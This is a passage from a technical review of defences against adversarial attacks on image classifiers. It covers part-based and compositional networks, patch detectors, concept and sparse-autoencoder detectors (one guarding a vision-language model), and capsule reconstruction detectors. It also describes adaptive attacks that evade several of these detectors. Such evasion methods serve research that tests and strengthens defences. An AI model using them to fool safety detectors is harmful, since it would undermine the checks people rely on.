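The more specific part types improved accuracy on normal signs but not under attack. The version with the 0.95 threshold was nearly as accurate as VGG-16 on normal signs but lost much of the protection against attacks, presumably because images that the ordinary network confidently misclassifies are never passed to the compositional one. Under the Sparse-RS attack, the plain compositional network still classified 35% of images correctly, compared with 29% and 23% for the two combined versions.

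For several signs, the network located the patch correctly but still misclassified the sign as a similar one, because the patch covered the detail that distinguished them.

### Classifiers that must find the parts first

Compositional networks learn unnamed part types. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROCK, which instead uses named parts and written rules. ROCK's network learns from images in which people have outlined the parts. It assigns each cell of a 28 × 28 map to the background or to a part such as "bird head", but doesn't output the object's class.

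A separate step works out the class from the map. For each candidate class, it keeps the largest connected region of each part and checks a list of links, such as a bird's head touching its torso. The score for class c is

S_c = Σ_r N_r m_r P_r / Σ_r N_r,

where N_r is the number of times link r occurs in the training images, m_r is 1 if the two parts touch and 0 otherwise, and P_r is the network's total confidence over the cells of both parts.

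Suppose the bird class has two links, head to torso with N = 800 and torso to wing with N = 200, and their confidences are 150 and 120. The score is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 120 = 144. If an attack erases the wing, the score falls to 120. If it separates the head from the torso, the score falls to 24. A link requires only that the two parts touch, so a head attached to the wrong end of the torso would pass.

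Li and colleagues tested ROCK with small perturbations, not patches. The contact test gives a yes-or-no result and therefore has no gradient to follow, so they designed five white-box attacks that avoid it. Four corrupt the part map by pushing it towards random parts, towards the parts of another image, towards pure background, or away from the correct parts. The fifth ignores the contact test and lowers the rest of the score.

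On ten classes of everyday objects, ROCK and ResNet-50 both classified about 80% of normal images correctly. With changes of at most one brightness level per pixel, the most damaging of the five attacks reduced ROCK's accuracy to 28.2%, while a standard white-box attack reduced ResNet-50's to 3.5%. With changes of up to two levels, ROCK's accuracy fell to 8.6% and ResNet-50's to zero. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to ROCK, reduced ROCK's accuracy further, to 23.3% at one level and 5.7% at two.

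Even these figures may be too favourable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose lead author also led the work on ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK's non-differentiable step could make it look more robust than it is. An attacker who has to approximate the missing gradient may fail because the approximation is poor, even though a successful perturbation exists.

ROCK's results show how large such an error can be. A query-based attack that changed pixels by up to eight levels left its accuracy at 52.3%, while a white-box attack with changes of two levels left it at 8.6%. An attacker allowed eight levels could also use the two-level perturbation, so the query-based attack overstated ROCK's accuracy under attack by more than 40 points. The black-box results for compositional networks could be misleading in the same way.

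The missing gradient also makes it hard to tell how much the written rules contribute. Under perturbations of one level, accuracy was 19.4% with parts alone and 27.5% with the contact rules added. The rules are the step without a gradient, so some of that gain may reflect weaker attacks. ROCK's advantage was smaller with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at eight levels, the best ROCK with its usual network reached 31.7% accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier, a larger model, reached 29.1%.

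Sitawarin and colleagues also segmented parts first, but passed the resulting map to a small neural classifier instead of a set of rules. Li and colleagues report that this model classified 85.6% of normal images correctly, and 39.4% under perturbations of eight levels. The classifier distinguished only 11 broad categories, because few datasets had outlined parts.

PartImageNet++ was meant to remove that obstacle. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining about 3,300 kinds of part in 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Li and colleagues used the dataset to train a segmentation network, which then labelled the parts in the rest of ImageNet's training images. Their classifier, MPM, has extra layers that predict part maps from three depths of the network during training. MPM drops those layers afterwards and outputs the class directly, which avoids both the extra computation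 and the missing gradient.

The benefit was small at this scale. All the models compared were adversarially trained. With perturbations of up to four levels, MPM classified 39.1% of images correctly, compared with 38.1% for the same network without part labels. A version that segmented parts first reached 38.7% with more than twice as many parameters. MPM also slightly improved accuracy on normal images, from 67.1% to 67.8%. However, MPM is less useful than ROCK for flagging bad inputs because it produces no part map at inference, so there is nothing to compare with the label.

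### Found in a small region, lost in the whole picture

A patch detector can check for a broken spatial pattern without a model of parts. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, studied patches that hide people from YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO can often recognise a person from a face or the lower body alone. In a normal picture, if YOLO detects a person in a small region, it should still detect them when the region grows. With a patch, YOLO may detect the person in a region that excludes the patch, then fail to detect them once the region includes enough of it.

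The check divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 blocks and starts from the block with the highest probability of a person. It adds neighbouring blocks in the most promising direction and runs YOLO again after each step. Once YOLO finds a person, the check expands the region towards the blocks with the most varied pixels, because patches tend to have a lot of detail in a small area. It raises an alarm if YOLO stops detecting the person or, when several people are present, detects fewer of them.

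The check caught 95 of 100 patched images and raised no false alarms on 100 normal ones. It also caught all 20 pictures of people in T-shirts printed with an adversarial pattern, without adjustment. Because only 100 normal images were tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would matter for a camera that records thousands of frames an hour. The check took about 1.5 seconds per image, so Liang and colleagues suggest applying it to a sample of frames.

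Liang and colleagues considered a faster check, a simple co-occurrence rule that compares the number of faces with the number of people. They rejected it because an attacker could wear the patch on their back and turn away from the camera. The growing region doesn't need a visible face, but the patch must leave enough of the person uncovered. They argue that attackers would avoid very large patches because such patches are conspicuous.

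Half of the patched images came from an improved attack that Liang and colleagues designed to evade their other defence, which greys out the pixels that contribute most to the "person" output. Of these 50 patches, 28 evaded that defence and only three evaded the growing region. However, the attack wasn't adapted to the growing region. An attacker who knew about this check could optimise a patch to hide the person at every step, and the experiments don't show how hard that would be.

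### Patches that don't match their surroundings

In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues present APEX, a patch detector that mainly analyzes pixels and uses the object detector only to decide where to search. Patches usually push a person's detection score below the normal threshold of about 0.5, but seldom to zero. APEX therefore collects every box scoring above 0.1. It examines each box separately so that a tiny patch isn't missed against a large background.

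Within each box, APEX computes two maps. The first blurs the image and measures the mutual information between neighbouring blocks P and Q:

I(P; Q) = Σ p(u, v) ln[ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

where p(u, v) is the share of matching pixel positions with brightness u in one block and v in the other. The value is zero if the brightness in one block reveals nothing about the brightness in the other. Neighbouring regions of a natural image usually depend on each other in a stable way, and a patch disrupts this. The second map looks for abrupt changes in the strength and direction of edges. APEX combines the two maps, keeps the most suspicious 15% of pixels, and uses a general segmentation model to find the exact outline of each suspicious region. Another network then fills in the region from its surroundings.

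APEX raised the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 38.5% to 90.2% against AdvPatch, a common printed patch. Average precision summarises how well a detector finds objects without reporting false ones. Patches that look like natural objects were harder to find. APEX found 62% of LAP patches, which resemble flowers, compared with 82% of AdvPatch patches.

APEX also marked too much of the surroundings in 6% of images with noise-like patches, 11% with natural-looking patches and 19% with patches for infrared cameras. These images all contained a patch, so the figures aren't false positive rates for normal images. On abstract paintings, whose brushwork resembles adversarial textures, the rate rose to 28%. The full process took seven to nine seconds per image on one graphics processor.

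APEX needs no examples of patches, but it assumes that a patch lies on or near the object without covering it completely, leaves the detection score above 0.1, and differs statistically from its surroundings. Wang and colleagues designed a white-box attack against each stage of APEX. One tries to stop it from selecting the right boxes, one matches the patch's mutual information to that of the background, and one makes the patch's edges irregular.

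Against the three adaptive attacks, APEX restored the detector's precision to slightly below its level against ordinary patches. Wang and colleagues call this partial robustness and argue that such attacks can weaken a patch's statistical traces but not remove them. However, all three attacks modified AdvPatch, the patch APEX located most reliably. An adaptive version of a flower-like patch would be a harder test, because APEX already missed more than a third of ordinary flower-like patches.

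## Do small adversarial perturbations disturb the activations of named parts and concepts?

Small adversarial perturbations change a network's activations, often by a large amount in late layers, but the changes rarely amount to a named part that is missing or misplaced. Because a perturbation covers the whole image, a defence can't locate the affected region and ignore it, as it can with an adversarial patch, so it has to detect the changes in the activations. The best-known detector based on facial parts failed when other researchers tested it, and newer detectors mostly learn to recognise known attacks.

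### From fire truck to taxi

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) examined how attacks change the activations of five convolutional networks. They used three white-box attacks to push photographs from eight ImageNet classes, such as fire trucks, zebras and bananas, each towards a chosen wrong class. BIM and PGD take many small steps and limit how far each pixel can change. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

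The activations of attacked images became less similar to those of the original images with depth, and the similarity fell faster in later layers. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNetV3, the cosine similarity was only about 0.2 after BIM and PGD attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a smaller effect.

A detector never receives the original image, however, so a large change helps only if the new activations look abnormal by themselves. To see what they contained, Mikriukov and colleagues factorised them. The method writes the activation vector **a**(u) at each location u as a sum,

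**a**(u) ≈ Σ_k w_k(u) **m**_k,

in which all the numbers are zero or positive. Each direction **m**_k counts as a concept, and its weights w_k(u) show where in the image it is active. A person names each concept by looking at the regions where it is strong, and some have no clear meaning.

In one example, the attacks made ResNet18 classify fire trucks as taxis. The bottom of the cabin fell from the most important concept to the third. A windshield concept remained but highlighted different areas. BIM also produced a new concept that the researchers couldn't interpret. After the Carlini–Wagner attack, every concept still had a counterpart among the original ones, and mainly their importance changed. Checking only that the expected parts are present could miss such an attack. The factorisation used groups of images, so it doesn't show how abnormal a single attacked fire truck looks.

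Mikriukov and colleagues then factorised the changes the attacks made to the activations. For a given target class, similar directions appeared whichever class the image came from, and the three attacks shared many of them. Moving an image's activations along one of these directions could raise the network's confidence in the target class and lower its confidence in the original one. A detector could search for these directions, but it would then recognise attacks aimed at that class without testing any part configuration. The team left detection to future work.

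### Features that share directions

One explanation of adversarial perturbations starts from the observation that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each feature leaks into the readings of others. If **v**_j is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and a_i is the strength of feature i, the reading for feature j is

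r_j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (**v**_i · **v**_j).

Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the leakage is small and the network can learn to ignore weak readings, but an attacker can make many small leaks add up.

Suppose that the direction for "wheel" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and that wheel readings below 0.2 have no effect on the rest of the network. An ordinary photograph without wheels activates five of those features at a strength of 0.3, which produces a wheel reading of 5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15, below the threshold. A perturbation that activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.05 produces a reading of 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network responds as it would to a wheel.

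A wheel probe would make the same mistake, so a check that requires wheels would accept the false label "car". The evidence of the attack is in the 100 faint features, most of which may have nothing to do with cars, so a check on a handful of named parts would miss it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in small networks that had only 20 units for 100 features. When each feature was made rarer, the networks packed in more features and, with one exception, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made them pack in fewer. Nobody can yet control superposition in a full-sized network, so the evidence there is indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18 more accurately when it had been adversarially trained than when it had not, as one would expect if the adversarially trained versions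 packed in fewer features.

They also counted the sparse features active in ResNet18 for normal and attacked images. FGSM is a simple attack that changes all the pixels in a single step.

| Layer of ResNet18 | Normal images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

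The standard errors Gorton and Lewis give for these averages, each over 100,000 images, imply that the standard deviation across single images at stage 4 is about 22 features for normal images and 36 for PGD images. If the counts follow bell curves, the count at stage 4 would separate PGD images from normal ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC for FGSM would be only about 0.53, little better than guessing. At stage 1, the AUROC would be about 0.92 for both attacks. A detector that uses only the count at the last stage, where PGD has its largest effect, would therefore miss FGSM, the simpler attack. The count also doesn't show which features are active, so it can't be used to test co-occurrence or spatial structure.

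Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation exploits the leakage best. In their simplest networks, a matrix W encodes the input in a narrow layer, and each class c has a direction **w**_c along which the network reads the evidence for it. The perturbation that does most to favour class k over class j is proportional to

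Wᵀ(**w**_k − **w**_j).

The predicted perturbation changes every input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two classes, so it looks arbitrary to a person. PGD, which doesn't use this formula, produced perturbations with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones. The share of attacks that also worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' feature directions became more alike.

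Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. This is the best theoretical argument for checking co-occurrence, but the check must cover many features and detect weak activations. They also conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so a check designed to find leakage could miss attacks that work differently.

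### Eyes, noses and mouths

The idea of using named concepts to detect attacks is older than these explanations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a score for how strongly a concept such as stripes influences the prediction of a class. An appendix describes images that a one-step attack caused to be classified as "zebra". Their stripe scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras, and the appendix suggests using this difference to detect attacks.

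In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) turned a similar idea into AmI, a detector for single images. They reasoned that a face recognition network normally identifies a person by features that people can see, such as the eyes and nose, while an attack relies on signals that people can't interpret. AmI therefore strengthens the activations of neurons for facial parts, weakens those of other neurons, and checks whether the network still identifies the same person.

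To find the neurons for a nose, which they call its witnesses, Tao and colleagues made two kinds of edited photograph:

- They replaced the nose in one face with other people's noses, and looked for neurons that changed by more than the median for their layer.
- They copied the original nose into other faces, and looked for neurons that changed by no more than the median.

A witness had to pass both tests. The team used ten photographs and repeated the procedure for each eye and the mouth. Each part had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer of the network, VGG-Face. A small classifier given only the witnesses' activations correctly classified a part as present or absent in 94–99% of photographs from the dataset it was trained on, and in 85–98% from another dataset with different people.

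AmI then runs the image through a second copy of the network. In this copy, each witness activation v becomes

v′ = [ε + 1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ))] v,

where min and σ are the lowest value and the standard deviation of the witnesses in that layer, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. AmI reduces high activations in the other neurons and also trims and stretches some of their maps. If the two copies name different people, it flags the image. It never tests whether the eyes, nose and mouth form a normal combination or lie in the right places.

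Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of attacked images across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 9.9% of normal ones. Feature squeezing, an existing method that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. AmI's detection rate ranged from 85% on adversarial glasses to 99% on one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

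The paper's own ablations raise doubts about the explanation. Without the witnesses for the nose, AmI detected almost as many attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 9.9% to 27.4%. Weakening the other neurons without strengthening any witnesses also detected most attacks. These results fit a simpler explanation, in which many wrong labels are fragile and change after almost any disturbance of the activations, while the strengthened witnesses help normal images keep the right label. Strengthening an equal number of random neurons would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

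### The dispute over AmI

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI is not robust. Carlini made images that the original network mislabelled with high confidence, without designing them to evade AmI, and kept those that both copies of the network that AmI compares mislabelled in the same way. This worked for every face, so AmI detected 0% of the attacks, while it wrongly flagged 9.9% of normal images.

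AmI may have detected the original Carlini–Wagner images so well because that attack makes the smallest change it can, which tends to leave an image just across the boundary between two people. A modest change to the activations can push it back. An image misclassified with high confidence lies further from the boundary, so the same change is less likely to push it back.

Despite the 0% figure, AmI rejected many of the images Carlini made, and the median face took 25 attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, AmI would have accepted only about 2.7% of them. This offers little protection if an attacker can test images on their own copy of the detector and submit only one that passes, but a detector that limits or records failed attempts would be harder to beat this way.

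Carlini also criticised the original paper for not specifying which attackers AmI should withstand. The AmI researchers later told Carlini that they meant it to withstand changes of up to 0.01 of the brightness range, about a third of the limit in most other work. The successful attacks stayed within the 0.01 limit.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, replied that the outcome depends on β. They could not reproduce the original detection rates with the published value of 60, and could match them only by choosing a different β for almost every attack. The first two attacks in the table add a visible patch or a pair of glasses, each with two choices of false identity, and the last two are perturbations.

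| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second identity | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second identity | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

β matters so much because it controls how strongly the formula amplifies a witness's activation. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, AmI multiplies the activation by 1.20 when β is 60 and by 1.60 when β is 5, and it repeats this layer after layer. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose β to suit it.

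Ma and colleagues generated images with Carlini's code, and four of these images evaded AmI with β at 60. With β at 5, AmI flagged all four. Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that AmI still works against Carlini's attack, but they gave no false positive rate for the new setting.

Two of the same researchers, Ma and Ye (2025), supplied the missing figures in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They tested AmI on 6,705 attacked images with β at 5. It flagged all 1,320 that had fooled the network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that had not (92%). The images in the second group had also been attacked, so results for untouched photographs may differ. But the network still named the right person in them, and Ma and Ye count these alarms as false positives. Because AmI flagged most of the images in both groups, a flag is weak evidence that an attacked image fooled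 the network.

In a run on 4,264 images with β set to 60, AmI flagged only 10 of the 4,251 images that did not fool the network. It flagged 10 of the 13 that did, but 13 images are too few to give a reliable detection rate. For a few example images, whether AmI raised an alarm depended on the operating system and software library. Ma and Ye recommend more thorough evaluation, covering false positives and different environments, but do not propose a fix for AmI.

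The re-evaluations leave little support for AmI's original claim. Some attacks do produce labels that change when a network gives more weight to its neurons for facial parts. But neither re-evaluation reproduced the published detection and false positive rates with a single value of β, and the setting that detected Carlini's images flagged nearly every image. AmI compared two labels and never examined how the parts fit together, so the dispute doesn't refute structural checks in general.

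### Uncertain concepts

Newer detectors use the activations more directly. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a sparse autoencoder with concepts that people choose in advance, such as a beard or a bear's head. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, labels whether each concept is present in the training images, and a segmentation model outlines it. The autoencoder learns to predict these labels and outlines from a classifier's activations, and extra unlabelled features capture information that the named concepts don't cover.

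The detector uses only the presence scores. It treats each score s as a probability and measures its entropy, or uncertainty, which for a single concept is

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

Ding and colleagues flag an image if the entropy of its concept scores is above a threshold. The entropy is 0.69 when a concept score is 0.5 and 0.06 when it is 0.99. On faces, the detector's AUROC was 0.974 for a vision transformer and 0.940 for ResNet-18. On ImageNet, it was 0.948 and 0.869. These tests used only the FGSM attack.

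High entropy is different from a broken part configuration. If an attack makes a network confident that a face contains a wheel, the entropy stays low even though the combination is impossible. Concept-SAE also predicts where each concept lies. The detector does not use these locations, but a designer could build a spatial check on them.

Attacks don't always raise the entropy either. In the first layer of the transformer on ImageNet, average entropy fell from 0.225 to 0.171 under attack. In the ResNet-18 layer that Ding and colleagues used for detection on ImageNet, it rose only from 0.185 to 0.186, which makes the AUROC of 0.869 hard to explain. Ordinary mistakes also raised the entropy in most layers, so an alarm doesn't show whether an image was attacked or is just difficult. FGSM and PGD had very different effects on the feature counts in ResNet-18, so results on unseen attacks could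 also vary greatly.

### Features that respond to known attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which makes no assumption about how an attack should change the features. It finds out from examples. SAEgis adds sparse autoencoders to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that can describe images in words. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each image, SAEgis gives feature i the score

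(highest activation of i) × ln(1 + number of image tiles where i is active).

It averages the scores over 800 clean and 100 attacked images and selects the 256 features whose average rises most under attack. It then flags a new image if its tiles activate, on average, more of these features than a set threshold. It sets the threshold using only clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of 2%.

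The 256 features form a learned attack signature and need not correspond to parts. SAEgis doesn't test whether they fit together and, unlike SAID, doesn't test whether they suit the predicted class. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images was not enough to detect the attacks, because its reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked images.

SAEgis can use the signature to detect unseen attacks only if it reads the right layers. The table gives the share of M-Attack images detected when the examples came from SSA-CWA, an older attack. The dense method compares ordinary activations, rather than sparse features, with the averages for clean and attacked images.

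| Detector | Photographs (NIPS17) | Photographs (LLaVA) | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, layer that passes images to the language model | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense method, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Results on a third attack, FOA-Attack, were within five points of these. Early vision layers mainly respond to edges and textures, so SAEgis probably recognises the fine texture of a perturbation more than any change in concepts. The dense method did about as well, so sparse features made little difference here.

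They helped more when the kind of image changed. Averaged over transfers between photographs and medical images, 93% of the alarms from three-layer SAEgis were correct, compared with 71% for the dense method, in test sets where half the images were attacked. When SAEgis was trained on medical images and tested on the NIPS17 photographs, it detected every attack, but its precision of 84.0% for M-Attack and 81.9% for FOA-Attack implies that it also flagged 19 and 22 of the 100 clean photographs, though its threshold was set to flag only two. The experiments did not include an attacker who tried to keep the activations of the 256 features low.

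### Seventy prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, come closer to checking co-occurrence structure. They use CLIP-like models, which score how well an image matches a text prompt. Each image receives scores for 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector condenses the scores into 43 numbers, and a small network learns to separate clean images from attacked ones.

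Some of the 43 numbers measure whether related prompts get similar scores. A graph links each prompt to those closest in meaning, and the detector computes

E = Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j)²,

where the sum covers all linked pairs, s_i is the score for prompt i and A_ij is the strength of the link. Two linked animal prompts with scores of 0.30 and 0.28 add 0.0004 to E if the link has a strength of 1. If an attack lowers the second score to 0.20, they add 0.01, or 25 times as much. Other numbers measure how far the strongest groups depart from their usual pattern in clean images. The prompts describe whole images, so the detector has no information about where parts lie.

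In an ablation on small CIFAR-10 photographs attacked with PGD, the relations between prompts improved detection, but a stability test unrelated to structure improved it more. At a false positive rate of 5%, summaries of the seven groups alone detected 74.1% of attacks. Adding the graph of relations between prompts raised this to 84.0%. Adding the stability test instead, which measures how much the scores change when the image is shifted or blurred slightly, raised it to 88.3%. All the features together detected 92.9%.

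After training only on PGD attacks, the detector also had AUROCs of 90% to 99.8% on four other attacks, across three datasets and three models. One of the four bends the image instead of changing its brightness. But because it was still trained on attacked images, these results don't show that the prompt scores would look abnormal to a detector trained only on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the model's confidence in its top class sometimes gave a higher AUROC than the full profile of 43 numbers.

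The detector performed worse when attacks took it into account. Its AUROC averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, compared with 98% or more for the same three attacks in ordinary tests on a similar model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that four detectors based on distances between activations did worse under the same conditions, averaging 65% to 75%.

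## Does rebuilding the image from the predicted object expose an attack?

A detector can check a network's label by rebuilding the image from the predicted object and comparing the result with the input. In tests, this exposed most ordinary attacks on small images of digits and clothing but far fewer on photographs, and attacks that were also designed to produce a good match often evaded it. The idea comes from capsule networks, which are meant to represent parts and their arrangement explicitly, but most of the evidence suggests that detection works because of the rebuilding rather than the explicit representation of parts.

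### Parts that vote

A capsule network groups neurons into capsules, each of which outputs a vector for one object or part. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced a version in which the vector's length is the probability that the object or part is present, and its direction represents the pose (position, size, orientation and similar properties). The network uses the pose of each part to predict the pose of the whole, whereas compositional networks store where the parts of each class usually lie.

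These predictions are called votes. *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product* (Zhao, Wang and Huang, 2020) repeats a standard example in which a mouth and a nose each predict the pose of a face. If the predictions match, the mouth and nose are in the right positions relative to each other.

Part i votes for whole j by multiplying its output **u**_i by a learned matrix W_ij. The capsule for the whole adds up the weighted votes and shrinks the result to a length below 1:

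**s**_j = Σ_i c_ij W_ij **u**_i and **v**_j = (‖**s**_j‖² / (1 + ‖**s**_j‖²)) · **s**_j / ‖**s**_j‖

The weight c_ij sets how much part i's vote counts towards whole j. Each part's weights start out equal and always add up to 1. After each pass, the network shifts a part's weight towards the wholes whose outputs have a large scalar product with that part's votes for them. This procedure is called routing by agreement.

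Suppose a nose and a mouth can each belong to a face or a car, so each weight starts at ½. A vote of (2, 0) predicts an upright face, (0, 2) a face on its side, and (−2, 0) a face upside down.

| Nose's vote | Mouth's vote | Weighted sum | Length of the face vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.80 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.67 |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, each vote has a scalar product of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with the face vector. If the votes for a car cancel out, their product is 0, and the weight on the face rises to e^1.6/(e^1.6 + 1) = 0.83. The face vector's length then grows to 0.92 on the second pass. In the middle row, turning the mouth through a right angle reduces the length only from 0.80 to 0.67, so the sum can remain large even when a part is wrongly oriented.

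Sabour and colleagues trained their network on handwritten digits without labelling any parts. Its 1,152 lower capsules vote on ten digit capsules, but a lower capsule need not represent a stroke that a person would recognise. The network misclassified 0.25% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network with about four times as many parameters.

### Drawing the winner

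The network also had a decoder, a second network that learned to redraw the input from the capsule of the correct digit, with all the other digit capsules set to zero. Its purpose was to make each capsule retain the details of its digit, such as slant and stroke thickness. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, used the decoder as an attack detector. DARCCC gives the decoder the capsule with the longest vector, which determines the predicted label, and flags the input **x** if

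‖**x** − r(**v**_winner)‖ > θ,

where r(**v**_winner) is the drawing. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.

Suppose an attack makes the network label a 7 as a 1. The decoder then draws something like a 1, without the 7's horizontal bar. If the bar covers 25 pixels that are white in the input (brightness 1) and black in the drawing (brightness 0), those pixels alone produce a distance of √25 = 5.

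Frosst and colleagues set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances for normal validation images, which gives a false positive rate of 5% and requires no examples of attacks. They used three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also added decoders to two ordinary convolutional networks. One decoder received only the neurons assigned to the predicted class, and the other received the whole last hidden layer.

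*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) tested the same method on the same datasets. The table gives the share of all attacked images that received the attacker's chosen label and escaped detection. The attacker knew the model's parameters but did not try to evade the detector.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini–Wagner |
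|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 46% | 90% |
| Ordinary, drawing from the predicted class | 0% | 8% | 28% | 37% | 90% | 93% |
| Ordinary, drawing from the whole layer | 0% | 47% | 19% | 81% | 86% | 94% |

PGD made the capsule network assign the chosen label to 84% of house-number images. The detector caught 45% of these successful attacks (38 of every 84), 82% of those on clothing, and all of those on handwritten digits. The capsule network usually did best, but when PGD could produce any wrong label, 51% of the attacked clothing images fooled it without raising an alarm, compared with 24% and 34% for the ordinary networks.

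### Wrong object or just noise?

A large distance doesn't prove that the network named the wrong object. On MNIST, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. If an attack changed half of the 784 pixels by that much and the decoder reproduced the clean digit perfectly, the distance would still be 0.3 × √392, or about 5.9, which is more than the missing bar of the 7 contributes.

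Two findings suggest that noise explains part of the result. Frosst and colleagues reported that DARCCC flagged perturbed images whether or not their labels had changed. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, was much harder to detect than PGD.

The same property makes the method useful for detecting distribution shift. Qin and colleagues also tested it on digits with artificial corruptions. Fog made the capsule network misclassify 83.7% of digits, and the detector flagged every error. Reduced contrast made it misclassify 92.0%, and the detector again flagged every error, whereas for the two ordinary networks, errors on 32.6% and 49.4% of all digits went unflagged. Blur was harder, and the detector missed the capsule network's errors on 4.1% of digits.

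### Attacks that aim for a good drawing

The distance between an image and its reconstruction changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can reduce it with the same method they use to change the label. Qin and colleagues built a reconstructive attack that alternates between two steps. The first moves each pixel by up to cβ in the direction that favours the wrong label. The second moves each pixel by up to c(1 − β) in the direction that brings the image closer to its reconstruction. The step size is c, and β sets the balance between the two goals. They chose β separately for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible.

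The table shows the results for attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label. In each cell, the first number is the share of attacked images that received that label, and the second is the share that received it and escaped detection.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 50.7% / 33.7% | 53.7% / 29.8% | 82.0% / 79.2% |
| Ordinary, drawing from the predicted class | 98.6% / 68.1% | 78.1% / 72.0% | 99.0% / 97.9% |
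| Ordinary, drawing from the whole layer | 95.5% / 71.2% | 94.6% / 88.4% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

The table uses the appendix's figures for the middle network on Fashion-MNIST because the main text's higher figures, 89.8% and 84.4%, match the appendix's results for a different attack.

On handwritten digits, avoiding detection reduced the attack's success rate against the capsule network from 86% with ordinary PGD to 50.7%. On house numbers, the success rate hardly changed and most of the protection disappeared. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, 97.5% of attacked house numbers fooled the capsule network and evaded its detector.

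Attackers without access to the parameters did much worse. When they trained a copy of the network on MNIST and attacked the copy, 1.0% of the images both received the chosen label from the original capsule network and escaped detection, compared with 11.0% and 4.8% for the ordinary networks.

### A five that becomes a zero

Many of the images that got past the capsule network had come to look like the target class. Qin and colleagues took a random sample of house numbers that the attack had pushed towards 0, and a person would read many of them as 0. This rarely happened with the ordinary networks. Success against the capsule network also depended strongly on how similar the original and target classes looked. Frosst and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they tried to turn pictures of clothing into trousers, and they never succeeded with a shoe.

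Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, tested this impression on people. They used a stronger capsule detector, which raises an alarm if any of three checks fails:

- the drawing from the winning capsule must be close enough to the input;
- it must be closer than the drawings from the other class capsules;
- the network must give the drawing the same label as the input.

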